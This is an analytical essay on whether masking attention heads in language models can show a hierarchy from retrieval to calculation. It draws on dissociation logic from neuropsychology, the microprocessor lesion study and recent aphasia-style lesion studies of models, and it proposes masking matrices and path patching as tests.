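Ma and colleagues conclude that lower-level heads "modulate" higher-level ones, but they scaled or shifted a head's whole output without changing individual connections between heads. The 118 retrieval heads and 59 calculation heads form 6,962 possible pairs, minus those in which the calculation head is not in a higher layer. A researcher could start by patching all of these connections together, using the newspaper question with the price changed to $60. If the answer moved from $36 towards $27, the researcher could then test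 which pairs were responsible.

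## What a dependency ordering would imply about the computation

Suppose researchers repeat the masking tests with all the controls that earlier studies lacked. They give the model correct earlier answers, compare the results with masking random heads from the same layers, and test in both directions. They find that masking the retrieval heads ruins calculation, while masking the calculation heads leaves retrieval intact. This one-way pattern is a dependency ordering. It would show that calculation depends on something in the retrieval set, and suggest that retrieval doesn't depend on anything in the calculation set, unless other heads made up for the loss. But several different mechanisms could produce this pattern, and "hierarchy" can refer to more than one of them.

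### Four meanings of "hierarchy"

| Claim | In the newspaper question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Order in time: retrieval happens before calculation | The model finds the 80 before it works out the 36 | The layer or token at which each result appears |
| Input: calculation uses what retrieval delivers | A calculation head reads the 80 that a retrieval head wrote | Changing only that 80 to 60 turns the answer into $27 |
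| Precondition: every task needs the retrieval heads | Without them, the model can't make sense of the question | Damage to all tasks, including ones with nothing to retrieve |
| Control: retrieval heads determine what calculation does | They make the model take 45% of the price instead of subtracting 45 | Changing their signal leads to a different operation on the same numbers |

Any of these relations can hold without the others. The model finds the price before the percentage but doesn't use the price to find the percentage. A pocket calculator needs its battery for every sum, but the battery supplies none of the numbers. In the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 Small, some heads steer others towards "Mary" without passing on the name, so they control those heads without giving them the usual kind of input.

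A computational hierarchy requires the input claim to be true, but masking is better suited to testing for a precondition. Masking can also help test for order in time if researchers mask the heads for only part of an answer and find the point after which masking no longer harms the answer. To test for input or control, they have to change what one group of heads sends to another, for example by path patching.

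Ma and colleagues write that lower-level heads "modulate" higher-level ones, which sounds like a claim about control. Masking a whole set of heads can disrupt later heads without showing that the masked heads modulate them. To show modulation, researchers would have to turn the retrieval heads' output up and down by degrees, keep the numbers in the prompt the same, and find that the calculation heads respond in a graded way.

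Their experiment on strengthening heads comes closer to this, but they strengthened the retrieval heads only on questions whose answers the model could copy from a paragraph, where Qwen3-4B improved from 51% to 69%. They report no math scores for these heads. Strengthening the semantic-understanding heads produced small gains in math, but these don't show control either, because a model that understands a question better will also calculate better.

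The published results therefore fit the precondition claim best. The retrieval heads' position in the middle layers gives some support to the claim that retrieval comes before inference, but neither the input claim nor the control claim has been tested directly. If there is control in the newspaper question, inference may well control retrieval, because the model has to represent the task as calculating a discount before it can select which numbers to retrieve.

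### Dissociations in brain-damaged patients

Neuropsychologists have long tried to infer how the mind is organised from the abilities people lose after brain damage. When damage impairs one ability and spares another, they call it a dissociation. If a second patient shows the reverse, the two patients together form a double dissociation. Davies's *Double Dissociation* (2010) traces the term to Hans-Lukas Teuber, who in 1955 discussed patients whose temporal-lobe damage impaired their ability to tell things apart by sight. Teuber argued that even if they could still do so by touch, sight might simply be more vulnerable to this damage. He called this possibility "hierarchy of function", so a hierarchy in his sense could mean only that one function is easier to impair than another.

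Karl Lashley's earlier experiments on rats show how this can happen. Destroying more than 15% of the cortex, in any location, seriously impaired a rat's ability to run a complex maze it had learned. Losing as much as 50% did not affect its ability to run a simpler maze. A rat that had lost 30% would therefore do badly in the complex maze but still run the simple one, even though no part of its cortex was reserved for complex mazes.

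A dependency ordering combines two patterns that neuropsychologists distrust. The first is an association, in which masking the retrieval heads impairs both retrieval and calculation. Davies explains that an association may arise when one injury damages two separate systems that lie close together in the brain. Masking could likewise impair both abilities if the list of retrieval heads also contained calculation heads. The second is a one-way dissociation, in which masking the calculation heads impairs only calculation. This may happen because calculation is harder than retrieval.

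In memory research, evidence from patients counted against a proposed hierarchy. In the dominant model of the 1960s, information reached long-term memory through short-term memory. The patient HM, who had lost parts of both temporal lobes in surgery, could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. This fits the model, since the surgery could have damaged only what long-term memory needs in addition to short-term memory. But the model also implied that nobody with impaired short-term memory could have normal long-term memory. After a head injury, the patient KF could recall only the first of two digits, yet he learned new material normally. Psychologists then began to favour models in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store that was impaired in KF.

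A finding that calculation can fail while retrieval survives fits a hierarchy, but it also fits two separate systems, as HM's case did. The equivalent of KF would be a masked model that can't state the newspaper's price when asked but still works out the right discount from the question. One well-controlled case like this would count strongly against the claim that calculation needs the retrieval heads.

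### When one task is more fragile

In a 1988 book that Davies discusses, Tim Shallice showed that even a double dissociation can arise from a single system. Suppose retrieval and calculation use the same pool of heads. Retrieval withstands light damage and then collapses, while calculation declines steadily:

| Damage to the shared heads | Retrieval | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
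| Light | 95% | 60% |
| Heavy | 5% | 20% |

The model does worse at both tasks after heavy damage than after light damage, as one would expect if there were only one system. But a researcher who compared the two tasks within each row might conclude that the lesions had hit two different systems, because the model seems to have a problem with calculation after light damage and does worse at retrieval than at calculation after heavy damage.

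Shallice therefore recommended comparing lesions within each task. Retrieval must be worse after one lesion than after the other, and calculation must show the reverse. Different amounts of damage to a single resource can't produce this crossover if having more of the resource never makes either task worse. Retrieval and knowledge recall show the crossover in Qwen3-8B, but in Llama 3.1 8B they show it only when measured by average COMET score.

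John Dunn and Kim Kirsner proposed a stricter criterion in 1988, called reversed association. Kadlec and van Rooij describe it as sufficient to infer at least two underlying processes. It requires two tasks to rise and fall together across some conditions and to move in opposite directions across others. For example, three masks might give these scores:

| Mask | Retrieval | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
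| X | 90% | 80% |
| Y | 60% | 50% |
| Z | 80% | 30% |

Both scores fall from X to Y, but from Y to Z retrieval improves while calculation gets worse. One resource could not determine both scores, because they would then always move in the same direction or always in opposite directions. But the result would show only that there are at least two processes, which could be independent, or either could provide input to the other. Dunn and Kirsner returned to the question in a 2003 editorial, *What can we infer from double dissociations?*, and other researchers responded in the same journal issue.

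### Dissociations without modules

A crossover can occur even when a system has no separate part for each task. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, trained a network to get from the spelling of a word to its meaning. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, so their processing benefited more from the network's recurrent connections, which feed activity back into it, and relied less on its feed-forward connections. Damage to the feed-forward connections mainly hurt performance on abstract words, and damage to the recurrent connections mainly hurt performance on concrete ones. The network used both kinds of connection for both kinds of word, although the usual reasoning from a crossover would give each kind of word its own module.

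Attention heads could work the same way. If retrieval and calculation both used the same two groups of heads, but retrieval relied mostly on one and calculation mostly on the other, masking would produce a double dissociation. The labels "retrieval heads" and "calculation heads" would then describe a difference in degree.

Chance can also produce dissociations. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism and attributed them to the tails of a bell curve. Suppose random damage affects two tasks equally on average, but the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 10 points. Among 1,000 random lesions, about 23 would favour one task by more than 20 points, and another 23 would favour the other. A researcher who reported only the most striking lesion in each direction would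 seem to have found two modules.

Lesions can also fail to reveal an organisation that exists. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* reports a case study in which researchers systematically damaged a simple electrical system, and concludes that double dissociations typically won't reveal the modules of a modular system.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, made a similar point with a chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I computer, and disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time, checking each time whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others.

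Some transistors were necessary only for Donkey Kong, but no transistor is specialized for that game. Each transistor belongs to a small circuit, such as one that adds two binary digits, and a particular game may or may not need that circuit to start. The chip also has a real hierarchy, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders form part of the arithmetic unit. None of this was apparent from the list of games that each lesion stopped.

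Jonas and Kording concede that lesions might have revealed more if the chip had performed the same operation at every step. *Cognitive Mirrors* uses single-function subquestions to try to isolate such operations. But even the simplest subquestion, about the newspaper's normal cost, requires the model to interpret the request, find the number and write it in the right format.

### What damage can still show

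Davies accepts that a double dissociation never proves that two modules exist, but argues that neuropsychologists don't need such proof. Like other scientists, they ask which theory best explains all the evidence. KF's case did not prove any particular model of memory right, but it made the strict hierarchy much harder to defend. Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) similarly used network models of spelling to argue that evidence from damage can constrain theories even when the boundaries between a model's parts are blurred.

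Language models also remove some of the difficulties of working with patients. Neuropsychologists have to assume that their patients' minds were all organised the same way before the injury, whereas researchers can make any number of lesions in exact copies of one model. The researchers can also choose the location and size of each lesion and undo it afterwards. The weights don't change after masking, so the model can't relearn a task as a patient might, although other heads may still compensate within a forward pass.

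Researchers could look for converging results by selecting retrieval heads separately with a probe, a copying score and a query-focused score, which would produce three rather different lists. If masking the heads on each list impaired calculation more than masking matched random heads, accidental overlap with the calculation heads would be a less likely explanation for the impairment.

Masking more heads in stages gives more specific predictions. Suppose researchers mask 10, 20 and then 40 retrieval heads, and at one stage the model finds both numbers for only 60% of the discount questions. If calculation uses those numbers and is otherwise unharmed, about 60% of the discounts should be right. If far fewer are right, masking must be affecting calculation in some other way. If nearly all are right, the model must be getting the numbers by another route.

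Researchers can control for differences in difficulty by choosing tasks that random masking impairs equally, perhaps by making the retrieval questions longer or the sums easier. In Llama 3.1 8B, random masking affects retrieval, recall and calculation about equally, and decision-making less. Fragility is therefore not a very good explanation for the later steps that failed completely when Ma and colleagues masked the retrieval or recall heads. A shared resource remains a better explanation for the effects of masking the retrieval heads.

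### A flat system with a row of zeros

A model could produce the same row of zeros without any connection from retrieval to inference. Consider a hypothetical model with 1,024 heads, whose list for each function is the same size as the one Ma and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B. Of the 118 heads on its retrieval list, 88 find requested facts. The other 30 are "readers", which combine the words of the prompt so that the model can interpret a subquestion. They are on the list because their outputs happen to differ most between retrieval steps and other steps.

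Every function needs the readers. The calculation, inference and decision heads use nothing from the 88 fact-finding heads and get any facts they need directly from the prompt. Suppose each group of heads works perfectly as long as two thirds of its members remain and fails completely otherwise. The lists overlap only by chance, and the earlier answers in the prompt are correct. The scores would then be:

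| Masked heads | Readers left | Retrieval | Calculation | Inference | Decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 on the retrieval list | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 59 on the calculation list | About 28 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 139 on the inference list | About 26 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 124 on the decision list | About 26 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 118 random heads | About 27 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
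| Only the 88 fact-finding heads | 30 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only the 30 readers | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Inference doesn't use the output of the fact-finding heads at all, even though the first five rows look like excellent evidence for a hierarchy. Masking the retrieval list destroys performance on every task, masking any other list leaves retrieval intact, and masking random heads does no harm. Giving the model correct earlier answers doesn't help it.

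The last two rows show the real organisation, but a researcher could produce them only by dividing the retrieval list correctly. The researcher could test which heads on the list the model needs for questions with nothing to retrieve, or patch the fact-finding heads to deliver 60 instead of 80, which would leave the discount at $36.

Llama 3.1 8B can't work exactly like this example. Some of its recall answers stayed correct when Ma and colleagues masked the retrieval heads, and losing readers couldn't explain the zeros for the recall heads. The example shows only that the retrieval row would not establish a link from retrieval heads to inference heads, even with better controls.

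### The full masking matrix

A more informative experiment would mask the heads for each of the eight functions in turn and test all eight functions every time, which gives a matrix of 64 scores. Ma and colleagues report 24 of them for Llama 3.1 8B. In this table, S marks a score from a single-step test and C marks one from a chain in which the masked model also wrote the earlier answers:

| Masked ↓ / Tested → | Retrieval | Recall | Semantic | Syntactic | Calculation | Inference | Logic | Decision |
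|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | S | S | – | – | C | C | C | C |
| Recall | S | S | – | – | – | C | C | C |
| Semantic | – | – | S | – | C | C | C | C |
| Syntactic | – | – | – | S | – | C | C | C |
| Calculation | – | – | – | – | S | – | – | – |
| Inference | – | – | – | – | – | S | – | – |
| Logic | – | – | – | – | – | – | S | – |
| Decision | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | S |

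The lower left quarter is empty because Ma and colleagues report no reverse tests, which would mask high-order heads and score low-level functions.

To fill in the matrix, researchers would use correct earlier answers throughout and record how much worse each score is than with matched random heads. With three functions, the main possibilities are:

| Organisation | Masking retrieval heads impairs | Masking calculation heads impairs | Masking decision heads impairs |
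|---|---|---|---|
| Separate functions | Retrieval | Calculation | Decisions |
| Ordering | All three | Calculation and decisions | Decisions |
| Shared resource on the retrieval list | All three | Calculation | Decisions |
| Fragile decisions | Retrieval and decisions | Calculation and decisions | Decisions |
| Cycle | All three | All three | All three |
| Shared resource on every list | All three | All three | All three |

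The ordering and a shared resource on the retrieval list predict the same masking results, except for whether masking the calculation heads impairs decisions. If retrieval fed calculation and decisions separately, the predictions would not differ at all. A cycle, in which each function uses the results of another, would produce the same masking results as a resource that all the lists share. In Shan and colleagues' counting task, what a model has already listed affects which record it retrieves next, which suggests that cycles are a realistic possibility. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to patch connections or mask the heads at different times.

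Real scores will be a mixture of these patterns. A simple way to separate them is to treat each loss as a sum:

loss = general harm from masking the set + fragility of the function + specific dependence

Suppose masking the retrieval heads lowers calculation by 60 points and decisions by 50, while masking the syntactic heads lowers them by 20 and 10. The retrieval mask lowers both by 40 points more than the syntactic mask does, and calculation falls 10 points more than decisions under either mask. These two differences explain the pattern, so nothing suggests a special link between retrieval and calculation. If masking the retrieval heads had lowered decisions by only 20 points, the same 10-point difference would predict a 30-point drop in calculation. The 60-point drop would then be 30 points larger than predicted, which would be worth investigating.

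When every score in a row is zero, as in the retrieval row in Llama, researchers can't tell whether calculation depends on the masked heads more than decisions do. They would need to mask fewer heads, so that most scores fell in the middle of the range. With 200 questions for each score, the matrix would require 12,800 short answers, and five random controls for each set of heads would require another 64,000.

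### Lesion studies modelled on aphasia

Experiments of this size are feasible. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) scored 112,426 outputs from damaged models for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language abilities after brain damage. They used five models with about a billion parameters each. Each lesion set to zero between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix of one layer. Another language model did the scoring, checking for 21 symptoms such as missing function words.

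Roll and colleagues treat each pattern of symptoms as a "controlled stress test" of the model rather than a description of what the damaged component normally does. One of their reasons is that damage, like masking, can put a model in a state that never occurred in training. If calculation fails when retrieval heads are masked, we learn how the model behaves without them, but this doesn't establish what they do in the intact model.

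Roll and colleagues found that damage to early layers mainly caused problems with meaning and grammar, while false starts and errors in the form of words peaked about 60% of the way through the layers. If meaning is higher-level than word form, this is the opposite of the order a simple low-to-high hierarchy would suggest. It doesn't establish a reversed hierarchy, because damage to an early layer also changes the input to every layer above it. Roll and colleagues tentatively suggest that later layers mainly turn content into text.

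The symptoms also occurred in different proportions than in people. The damaged models got stuck in repetition in 43% of outputs, compared with 11% of transcripts from AphasiaBank, a collection of speech mostly from people with aphasia. Unclear meaning was more common in the transcripts (45% versus 14%).

*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) emphasises the similarities between damaged models and people with aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and with poor grammar, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense. The researchers trained models on transcripts of each type of aphasia and ranked feedforward components by how much they contributed to learning it. Disabling the top-ranked components led to more systematic, aphasia-like declines than disabling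 the same number at random. This is good evidence that the choice of components matters, though a recognisable deficit doesn't show how the components are connected.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers removed attention heads to make a model's language resemble a given type of aphasia. The models told the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a sandwich, and a classifier judged the resemblance. The researchers first removed each head alone, then removed the most effective heads together until the classifier gave the target type a probability above 50%. Finally, they restored any heads whose removal wasn't needed for the effect. The procedure worked in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target.

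For the same model and task, the Broca and Wernicke sets shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller set, and they had about three times as many heads in common as chance would predict. On other prompts, the type of deficit appeared in only 1 of 184 answers, but general damage remained, with the median number of correct answers on 15 short questions falling from 8.5 to 4. The search had evidently found heads that mattered for language in general, and the specific diagnosis depended on the search prompt. A retrieval or inference label could be just as narrow if researchers test it only on questions like those they used to assign it.

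The researchers then restored the heads while the model read the prompt and removed them only while it wrote its answer. The targeted deficit disappeared in 53 of 54 cases, which suggests that the heads had their effect mainly during reading, as the readers do in the flat system. However, even random changes to the residual stream usually removed the deficit, mostly by turning the answer into nonsense. The same timing test on Llama's retrieval heads would be more informative, because researchers could check whether calculation returned to normal.

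Lesions are most useful when researchers already know something about a system's structure and predict the results from it. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund et al., 2026) compares how 88 patients and a damaged vision-language model named 175 pictures. The model chooses words partly by meaning but has no stage that assembles their sounds. The researchers therefore predicted that the model and the patients would make errors of meaning on the same pictures, but would not match on errors that depend on sound, such as "mat" for "cat".

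The results largely agreed. Six of the eight types of response were correlated across pictures, with coefficients from 0.32 to 0.50. The two types predicted not to match, sound-related word substitutions and invented words unlike the target, had correlations of only 0.11 and 0.08. This success is slightly less impressive than it looks, because the initial prediction for two of the six matching types was ambiguous.

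Researchers could also test whether calculation depends on retrieval by checking which questions the model gets wrong. They could partly mask the retrieval heads and, in separate prompts, ask the model for the newspaper's price, the discount percentage and the discount in dollars. If calculation takes its numbers from those heads, the wrong discounts should mostly come from questions where the model also fails to find the price or the percentage. If the wrong discounts are spread evenly over all the questions, the model probably gets its numbers another way, and something else is causing the errors.
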